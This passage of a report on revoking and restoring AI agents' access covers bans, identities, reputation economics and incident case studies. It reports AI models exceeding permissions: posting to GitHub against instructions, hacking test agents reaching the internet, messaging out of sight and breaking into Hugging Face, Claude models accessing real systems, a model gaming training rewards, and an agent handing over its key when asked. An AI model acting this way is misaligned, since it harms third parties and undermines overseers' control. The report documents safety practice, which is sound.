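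A monitor can also flag normal work. Fernandez found that an early version of his scoring counted all of an agent's requests together, so frequent harmless operations in one area could cause refusals in another. For example, many price enquiries might block an important order. He corrected this by counting requests separately for each type of action and resource.

Attackers can provoke an agent's removal. In one demonstration, two injected requests and one legitimate one were enough to lock a company's purchasing agent. Someone who could keep placing text in the agent's tool results might trigger a new lock after each one ended, leaving the company without the agent. Eide and Holt warn that false monitoring signals can force a stop or conceal a real problem. They recommend using several monitors that check one another and searching the monitoring data for anomalies.

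They also make no lasting decision based on a single bad test score until someone repeats the result or rules out a measurement error. If every low score permanently reduced a system's authority, occasional faulty readings would eventually leave it with none. A suspension need not wait for this check.

An appeal gives the agent's owner a way to correct a mistaken removal. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns platforms that admit other people's agents, accepts temporary suspension before a full review when the danger is immediate and severe. When the risk is disputed or fixable, the paper calls for notice, a chance to fix it, an appeal and recertification. It also considers whether a platform might use safety as a pretext to exclude an agent.

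If the supplier's portal blocked the purchasing agent, the notice would have to identify the orders and the rule involved, so that the company could produce the manager's approval or repair the fault. Someone other than the person who imposed the block should decide the appeal. The agent should stay suspended until the appeal is decided, because otherwise an attacker could regain access by appealing. Eide and Holt also argue for offering a way back because operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have an incentive to hide problems instead of correcting them.

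## Keeping the old identity or issuing a new one

An agent that has met the conditions for return can come back under its old identifier or a new one. It needs new keys either way. The choice of identifier is a separate decision because other systems use the identifier to look up the agent's permissions, past conduct and unfinished work.

### Reasons to retire the old identity

Retiring the identifier protects the company against keys it doesn't know about. If an engineer once saved a second key for the purchasing agent on a laptop, the team may miss it when rotating keys. That key becomes useless once every service refuses the old identifier, regardless of the key used.

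In some systems the key and the identifier are inseparable. The address of an ordinary Ethereum account is derived from its key, and Algithami (2026) points out in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that whoever holds the key controls the account's assets. No issuer can take away that control, so if a thief may have copied the key, the agent has to move its funds to a new address.

A new identifier also prevents a returning agent from regaining forgotten permissions. Suppose someone added "purchasing-agent" to a payroll server's access list for a test two years ago. An agent that returns under that name regains the access, while one called "purchasing-agent-2" has only the new rights it is given. The company must still reserve the old name with a tombstone.

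Issuing a new name also makes the logs easier to read, because any later request under the old name is suspicious. If the agent keeps its name, an investigator has to compare key fingerprints to separate its requests from the intruder's.

### Reasons to keep it

The purchasing agent may have 40 open orders at the supplier, all under its old identifier. If it returns under a new one, the supplier may refuse to let it change a delivery date or send back faulty goods. An auditor who searches for the new identifier will find refunds without the purchases they belong to. The agent also has to register again with every service it uses, and each registration could give it more access than it should have.

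An agent that deals with strangers may have a reputation attached to its old name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital with two parts, the agent's average rating and the amount of evidence behind it. Retiring the name loses both, so a sound agent whose key was stolen has to win back its customers.

An agent that deserved its bad report may face little penalty if it keeps its old identity. In one version of the model, the report only changes a running average. If the newest report counts for 10%, an agent rated 0.9 that cheats and receives a zero falls only to 0.81 and keeps its long record. Other parties should therefore be able to see a serious incident as a separate entry.

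The company should usually keep the agent's identifier if it can list every permission attached to that identifier and every verifier can tell the new keys from the old. If either condition fails, retiring the identifier is safer, though it requires extra registrations.

### Return under a fresh name

A dishonest operator can escape a ban by using a new identity. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at MIT, argue that online accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, rather than because they are anonymous. A user banned for spamming can open another account or connect from another address.

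Gatta and colleagues calculate when this pays. Suppose a seller's agent handles orders worth *v*, can steal a share *θ* of that amount, and earns a fee of *f* per dollar if it delivers. Restarting under a new name costs *k*. The market may also hold a deposit of *s* per dollar of orders, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. Tying up each dollar of deposit costs the agent *a*. Leaving aside what good service costs, cheating earns more than honest work in the current period if:

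(*θ* − *f* − *s*(1 − *a*)) × *v* > *k*

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 dollars and could steal 60% of it. Its fee is 5%, restarting costs 500 dollars, and there is no deposit. Cheating then earns it 5,000 dollars more than honesty this period, so it has a reason to stay honest only if the old name's future profits are worth at least 5,000 dollars more than a new name's. A deposit of about 5,100 dollars would remove the immediate gain, but if *a* is 2%, it would cost an honest agent about 100 dollars per period, a fifth of its fee.

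Reputation doesn't always make honesty more profitable than theft. A better record brings more future business, but also larger orders, so there is more to steal.

New names can be very cheap. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, an open registry for agents that started on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon ran on two other blockchains. By 13 May it held more than 170,000 agents. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The paper flagged between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as Sybils, or coordinated fake identities. Removing those reviewers' ratings left 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum with no ratings, and 77.9% and 86.8% on the other two blockchains.

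These figures come from one young registry in which most entries are placeholders. Between 3% and 15% of the agents had a valid registration file and at least one working address.

### Why newcomers pay when names are free

Economists worked out the consequences of names that anyone can get for free long before such registries existed. In a 1999 working paper, *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (final version published in a journal in 2001), Friedman and Resnick model a large group of players who meet in random pairs and, in each round, choose whether to cooperate or cheat.

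| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 1, the other gets 1 | You get −1, the other gets 2 |
| **You cheat** | You get 2, the other gets −1 | You get 0, the other gets 0 |

After each round, a share *α* of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each identifier, but a player who takes a new identifier looks exactly like a newcomer.

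If nobody can change names, players can easily sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. A cheater gains 1 now but can expect to lose 2 in the next round. If new names are free, a cheater can avoid this punishment by changing his name. The group could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end all cooperation.

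The arrangement that survives mistakes is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway. This has to happen just often enough that starting again is not worthwhile. Let *α* be 10%, so that players stay for ten rounds on average, and let *q* be the probability that an established player cheats a newcomer. A player who cheats and renames himself has a 90% chance of still being there for the next round. In that round:

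- he meets an established player 90% of the time, who may cheat him, which costs him 2
- he meets another newcomer 10% of the time, and has lost the chance to cheat that newcomer, which was worth 1

To cancel his gain of 1, the expected loss must satisfy:

0.9 × *q* × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1

This gives a *q* of about 58%. An honest newcomer then loses 1.05 on average in the first round and recovers about half of that by cheating later newcomers. Over ten rounds, the newcomer earns about 9.5 instead of 10. Players who leave early do worst. A player who stays for only one round ends slightly below zero and would have done better not to join.

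Across the group, the loss is *α*/(2 − *α*), or 5.3% in this example. It would be 11% if a fifth of the players left after every round, so the loss is greater in markets full of short-lived agents.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where mistakes happen, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. Established players must be sufficiently better off than newcomers to make starting over unattractive, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. Limiting newcomers to small transactions wastes more, because they lose business that nobody else gains. The staged return described earlier is wasteful in the same way.

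An entry fee can replace the dues, but it works badly if some players are much richer than others, because a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps out the poor. A bond that players forfeit only if they cheat is fairer, but someone has to decide who cheated.

### What a ban can attach to

A ban has to use an identifier that services can recognise when the agent comes back. The choice of identifier determines how easily the agent can evade the ban and who else the ban shuts out.

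| The ban attaches to | How the banned party evades it | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Registers another name | Someone who later acquires the name in good faith |
| Key | Generates a new key | Sound agents that share the key |
| Host | Moves to another machine or network address | Other customers on the same machine or address |
| Code or model version | Changes a line of code, switches models or misreports the version | Every other customer who uses the same code or model |
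| Operator | Acts through another company or a borrowed identity | The operator's sound agents, and customers for whom it runs agents |
| Deposit | Pays again, if the gain is larger | Honest agents that can't afford it |

Banning an identifier or key is precise but easy to evade. It works well for a stolen key, because the thief can't get a new key accepted as the purchasing agent's, but it does little against a fraudulent seller who can register again for a few cents.

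Banning a model version is the bluntest of these. If the supplier's portal refused every agent built on the model behind one fraudulent buyer, it would turn away thousands of ordinary customers, whose agents have different instructions, memory and owners. The portal also can't usually see which model an agent runs on, so it would have to trust the agent's statement or require attestation. The ban makes sense only if the model is at fault, for example if one sentence reliably makes it disclose payment details. Even then, the portal should admit customers who can show that their controls block the attack.

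Banning the operator stops the same people from returning under another name, but someone must first identify them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare this identification to the checks banks make on new customers. Even then, the operator may be abroad, insolvent or impossible to find. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) warns that pseudonymous blockchain accounts can prevent anyone from tying harm to a particular agent.

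Banning an operator's account could also exclude users who had nothing to do with the offence, because some platforms register agents for others. Xiong and colleagues found that 1% of the accounts on Ethereum owned 58.5% of the registered agents, partly for this reason.

A market can limit how much any stranger can take instead of trying to recognise offenders. In *AgentValve* (2026), a design for payments between agents, honest agents decide how much exposure to extend to others. An attacker can create a thousand fake identities that vouch for each other, but this doesn't raise the total that honest agents have extended to the group. Newcomers get little credit at first, so honest strangers are again at a disadvantage because anyone can choose a new name.

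Who governs the other agents determines how many of these bans an operator can impose. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems under one organisation, systems under rules agreed by several organisations, and open environments with no central authority. The company can ban a host or a code version throughout its own systems. In a shared marketplace it needs the other members to apply the ban, and on the open internet it can only refuse to deal with the agent.

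### Updated and copied agents

A banned agent may come back with a new model or new code, or as a second copy of itself. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines a lasting agent by its identity record, memory and code, and treats the model and host as replaceable. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from one machine to another, and from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude. The agent kept its identity, memory, code version and task numbers, so a ban on the old model would have missed it.

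Their categories help decide how far a ban should reach. The last column of the table applies them to the purchasing agent, assuming it was banned because of the false supplier note that entered its memory on 10 March.

| Change | How Zhao and Zhao classify it | Does the ban still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New host or model | Migration of the same agent | Yes, because the memory moves too |
| New code | A new version in the same lineage | Yes, until someone repairs the memory |
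| A second copy running at the same time | Replication, with a shared lineage | Yes, if the copy includes the note |
| A separate agent with its own identity and private data | A fork, which is a new agent | Only if it inherited the note |

The answers depend on why the agent was banned. If the fault was in the instructions, new code might fix it, but a fork that used the old instructions would still be dangerous. A ban should therefore apply to the faulty part wherever it is used, and the registry needs to record which agents contain it. But if the operator committed fraud, replacing any part of the agent still leaves the same person in charge.

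Two copies of an agent carry the same identifier, so a service can't use it to tell which copy may act. Zhao and Zhao let one copy at a time hold authority and block the rest with fences like those described earlier. A malicious copy with its own working credentials can still act at services without a fence, and the operator must then revoke those credentials at each service.

A verifier also cannot establish whether an agent is the original or a copy by questioning it. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) presents tests of whether an agent acts in line with its declared identity, but expressly excludes proof that two running programs are the same security principal. A copy could pass such a test as easily as the original.

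Arbel and colleagues also describe an incentive problem, using the example of twins named Anna and Betty. If Betty offends and the law punishes Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the blame and hand her assets to Betty. Similarly, banning one of an operator's three copies of an agent achieves little if the other two can take over its work and money.

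### Linking the new record to the old one

If the company issues a new identity, it can preserve much of the old one's value by linking the two records. The new record lists the old identifier, the date and reason for the change, and the fingerprints of the retired keys. The old record points to the new one.

After a person approves the link between the old and new records, the company's registry should sign it with a key that the agent has never held. A signature from the old key isn't enough, because a thief with a copy could link the agent's history to an agent of his own. A signature from the new agent alone isn't enough either, because any newcomer could claim a respected agent's past. ERC-8004 has this second weakness, since an agent can list its supposed identities on other blockchains and, according to Xiong and colleagues, the registry doesn't verify them.

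Services should use the link between the old and new identities to find past incidents and match open orders, but the link should grant no permissions. A supplier could let the new agent return faulty goods from an old order but require fresh approval before it places another. Past incidents should count immediately, whereas good ratings should count only after someone has checked that they predate the compromise. These limits would leave a thief very little to gain from forging a link.

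Linking a new identity to the old one helps only when the operator admits the connection. Friedman and Resnick describe how eBay carried users' feedback over when they changed their names, though a user could avoid this by registering again with a new email address. An agent with no linked history therefore still has to start with little trust.

### The privacy objection

A persistent identifier lets services combine their information about its holder. Suppliers could compare the purchasing agent's enquiries and infer that the company is about to open an office. The risk is greater for someone whose personal agent asks questions in a health forum. Friedman and Resnick note that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some anonymity. *What's in a Name?*, an essay on the sociology of anonymity, contrasts reasons for anonymity, including protection and the free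 flow of communication, with reasons for identification, such as accountability.

Friedman and Resnick reply that accountability requires only that a person can't get a second name in the same setting. They propose one pseudonym per person for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a group of forums, which an intermediary certifies without learning what it is:

1. The applicant creates a new pair of keys for the pseudonym and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
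2. She signs the disguised key with the key for her true identity and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that she has never had a certificate for this arena, then signs the disguised key.
4. She removes the random number. The signature remains valid for her public key, which she can now show to others.

The intermediary knows that the person has a pseudonym but can't tell which one, unless it matches her request to a pseudonym that appears moments later. She can prevent this match by waiting before she uses her pseudonym. Ford and Strauss propose another way to enforce one pseudonym per person, by having people collect pseudonyms at in-person social events.

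A ban that covers a larger arena, such as all online auctions rather than a single site, is harder to escape, but it reduces privacy because more services can connect a person's activities. People can still get around a ban by borrowing or buying other people's identities, and companies can do so by founding subsidiaries. If each operator has one pseudonym per arena, a ban on one of its agents also excludes its other agents from that arena.

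A compromised key is harder to deal with under this scheme. If a thief copies the key to the pseudonym, its owner needs a replacement, but the intermediary has a rule against issuing one and doesn't know which pseudonym to cancel. The owner would have to reveal the pseudonym and provide some proof that the thief doesn't have, such as a recovery code stored offline since registration.

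## Removal and return in recent incidents

Salesloft, METR, OpenAI and Anthropic have each publicly described how they revoked access after an agent misbehaved or someone stole its credentials. In at least two of the incidents, the first revocation was too narrow, and the companies later had to revoke more access.

### Salesloft's Drift chat agent

Drift is a chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Its maker, Salesloft (now Clari + Salesloft), let customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. The company's page of security notices, *Trust Center*, says an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft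 Campaign* (2025) dates the theft of customers' data to 8–18 August. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hundreds of Salesforce accounts were targeted. Salesloft reported no fault in the chat agent's own behavior.

The table shows how the response widened and then partly reversed. The 20 August date comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the others come from Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) and Salesloft's notices.

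| Date in 2025 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesforce and Salesloft revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| By 26 August | Salesforce removes Drift from AppExchange, its marketplace for apps |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disables Drift's connection |
| 28 August, by 19:16 UTC | Salesforce disables the connections of all Salesloft products |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline everywhere |
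| 7 September | Salesforce restores Salesloft's connections, except Drift's |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online |

Revoking the tokens ended Drift's existing access, but Salesforce did not disable the connection itself until eight days later. In the meantime, a customer could apparently have authorised Drift again and given it new tokens. Mandiant, the security firm that Salesloft hired, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so the intruder might have been able to take the new tokens too.

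The early measures also covered only Salesforce. On 28 August, Mandiant warned that every service connected to Drift might be affected. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's client advisory, *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*, the thief had also used tokens from Drift's email product to get into Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace.

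Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens by replacing the client keys it managed centrally, but it could not revoke the fixed API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services. Clari/Salesloft told those customers to revoke the keys themselves at each service. The stolen records could also contain passwords and cloud access keys, which were the thief's main target. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these, so Google Cloud advised customers to search their data for exposed secrets and replace any they found. Workday, a software company that used Drift, disconnected it after learning of the problem on 23 August and began checking which of its suppliers used Drift.

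Salesforce cut off Salesloft's other products as a precaution, although Salesloft had seen no malicious activity on its main platform. That platform kept running, and its AI agents worked with the records they had last copied from Salesforce. When Salesforce restored the connections ten days later, it cited Salesloft's repairs and Mandiant's independent validation of them. Mandiant had also checked that Salesloft's main systems were technically separate from Drift's. The two companies' records had diverged by then, so Salesloft told customers in a status page entry, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), that staff would help them reconcile the data before synchronisation resumed.

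Drift returned to customers' websites on 16 September, and other connections followed gradually. Clari/Salesloft said the repairs included new credentials, better logging, shorter internal sessions and narrower privileges. Mandiant finished its investigation two weeks later, on 30 September, and reported no sign of a continuing compromise.

Salesforce had said that Drift would stay disabled until further notice, and it closed its advisory on 17 June 2026 without announcing a return. By then a return mattered less, because Clari + Salesloft had announced in March that it would gradually replace Drift with another company's product. It gave commercial reasons and did not mention the theft. Drift's maker and many customers had found the agent acceptable while Salesforce still refused it.

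### A key stolen from METR

METR is a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. In March 2026, according to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine that held a METR key for calling publicly available models. The machine's login failed, leaving the agents open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for the key, got it, and used it over three weeks to consume about 600,000 dollars' worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

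The theft went unnoticed partly because METR's tests often use models heavily and produce many error messages. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

The key and the agent needed different remedies. Replacing the key would have stopped the charges, but the attacker had also installed a separate login key on the machine and could have used it to steal the replacement. Switching off the machine would have prevented that but left the stolen key working elsewhere. Even on a clean machine, an agent that discloses its key when asked could disclose the next one, unless its software prevents the model from accessing the key.

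METR revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the machine, copied its disk, and replaced every credential on it. It also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR found no compromise beyond the one key, and an outside security consultant validated its findings. METR does not describe returning the machine to service. It tightened its rules on keeping METR credentials on other people's equipment and began reviewing applications before researchers put them on the public internet.

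In May, after a warning that attackers were targeting it, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. A few days later, it restored one service without noticing a flaw that could expose unpublished test data. An independent researcher later found the flaw. The attackers did not try that service again, so restoring it too early caused no known harm.

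### OpenAI's long-horizon model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why OpenAI withdrew one of its own models, which can work by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, the model took unwanted actions that tests before its release to staff had not revealed. In one case it published results on GitHub, although its instructions allowed it to post them only on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

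OpenAI paused internal access to the model. The company had quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants in a public model-training contest had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, which pausing access could not undo.

During the pause, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions, because individually acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. This decision is not independent, because the user is waiting for the result.

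Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. On 20 July 2026, several weeks after it began restoring access, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or the share of actions caught, and it notes that the model may not repeat the same behaviour in a replay. The severity ratings are also open to dispute. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out, and a reviewer who rated actions by their possible effects might have considered it serious.

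### The Hugging Face incident

The new safeguards covered ordinary internal use of the model. OpenAI deliberately left them off in tests of its models' hacking ability, and in July 2026 agents in those tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had interrupted and resumed the tests shortly before the break-in. On 5 July, its staff found that agents had taken control of a server that supplied software to the test machines. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the staff took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day they had also removed a shared credential from new tests and restricted the agents' requests. The tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents again reached the internet without permission, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

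The early repairs dealt with the server and the credentials, but the same models returned with the same tendencies. An internal team had noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

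An alert on 19 July led to a much wider removal.

| Date in July 2026 | What OpenAI cut off |
|---|---|
| 19–20 | The hacking tests in progress, 22 administrator accounts and six running workloads that models had created, and 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages |
| 20 | Any new run of the same test, and at first all outbound network access from the research test machines |
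| 23 | All reported workloads using the family of research models behind most of the activity, along with access to the models' weights |
| 25 | All training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 | One more saved version from the same family, which OpenAI had missed |

The last entry shows how hard it can be to find every copy of a model. OpenAI received a report on 23 July that all workloads using the model family had been shut down, but it found the remaining version six days later.

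GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, had also taken part in the incident, running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI left the public version in service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a later test, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This supports a narrower revocation than banning the model everywhere, although the evidence is OpenAI's own and came after it decided to keep the public version in service.

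OpenAI (2026) also reported that during the incident its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They had entered a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI could stop its agents but could not cancel other people's credentials, so it notified the services' owners.

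Hugging Face had already replaced two of its credentials when OpenAI contacted it about them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered through that exchange that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the surrounding systems. It deactivated and encrypted the main research model and restricted researchers' access to it, rather than trying to repair it for further use.

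On 26 August, OpenAI reported that some research workloads were slowly resuming, others needed further upgrades, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now required monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or tests. It also promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve a restart.

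For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, after an alert about the same kind of test, on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting such behaviour, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitor would detect a different kind of failure.

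### Anthropic's staged resumption

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were working in another company's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company paused and how much had resumed by 31 August.

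| Paused activity on unreleased models | Change before it resumed | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Internal hacking tests, paused briefly | A program that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person; stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running |
| Hacking tests by outside partners | New practices, including no internet access by default, a check of the environment before each test, and live monitoring | Running |
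| Higher-risk training environments, paused for several weeks | A similar blocking program, adapted for training | Most training running; some environments waiting for manual review or an improved blocking program |

A training environment is a set of simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards for good results. Anthropic paused only the riskier environments, so it could continue other training. Its publicly released models also remained available, with their usual safeguards against hacking.

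The blocking program and the stronger isolation limit what a model can do, but do not remove the causes of its behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges this and identifies two faults in how the models behaved. They may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic was still investigating both faults when the tests resumed, so the return relied on containment rather than proof that the cause was gone.

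In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect such serious misbehaviour. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured task with no permitted solution, but it still considers the most worrying behaviour difficult to identify reliably before release.

Two earlier decisions by Anthropic did more to remove a cause. In February 2026, the company saw that a model in training had begun to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before this began, and changed the training environments to prevent it from happening again.

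In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged problems such as broken tasks in more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated those environments only after they were repaired and passed a new certification. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

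### The cases compared

The table separates OpenAI's short interruption in early July from the wider removal that followed.

| Case | Access withdrawn | What stayed live | Stated basis for return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift at Salesforce, 2025 | Drift's tokens, then its connection, then all Salesloft connections | API keys that customers managed; Salesloft's main platform | Repairs that Mandiant validated | Other Salesloft connections returned after ten days; no announced return for Drift |
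| METR's stolen key, 2026 | The key, the machine, its other credentials and the researcher's access | The stolen key, for three weeks before METR acted | None given | No reported return for the machine |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, 2026 | Internal access to the model | The published method, which others had copied | Replays of earlier failures with new monitoring | Limited access restored |
| OpenAI's hacking tests, 5–7 July 2026 | The software server and the agents' credentials | The models, with unchanged behaviour | Repairs to the server and tighter limits on requests | Unauthorised internet access again on 8 July |
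| OpenAI after 19 July 2026 | The tests, the family of research models and network access | Public products; one overlooked model version until 29 July | Case-by-case review under new controls | Some work resuming by 26 August; main research model withdrawn |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Hacking tests and higher-risk training on unreleased models | Released models and lower-risk training | New blocking program, stronger isolation and rules for partners | Tests and most training running by 31 August |

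These cases are not enough to estimate how often a returning agent fails again. Even five independent returns without a relapse would be compatible with a true relapse rate of up to about 45%, by the same calculation used for the 300 test purchases. The sample is also selective because it includes only incidents that an organisation discovered and chose to describe.

Most of the evidence comes from the organisations responsible for the failures. Press coverage that relies on their statements, such as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) on Anthropic's pauses, adds little independent confirmation. Outside investigators provide a stronger check, but Salesloft itself hired Mandiant, and OpenAI's own lawyers hired the security firm CrowdStrike. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the behaviour of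 OpenAI's agents.

Some of the published dates conflict or mislead. Salesloft's notices give both 26 and 28 August as the day it engaged Mandiant. Pingoru's *Drift Temporarily Offline Effective Friday, September 5, 2025 at 6 a.m. ET* (2025), a copy of Salesloft's status record, lists the Drift outage at more than 70 days because Salesloft did not close the entry until 14 November, but Drift had been back online since 16 September, 11 days after it went offline.

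Each organisation also changed several things at once, and none reported on a comparison group of similar agents that returned without the changes. If a returned agent behaves well, the reason might be the new monitoring, narrower access, extra training or a lack of opportunities to misbehave. A failed return can be more informative. The events of 8 July show that repairing the server and revoking credentials were not enough to stop those agents, but not which additional measure would have stopped them.
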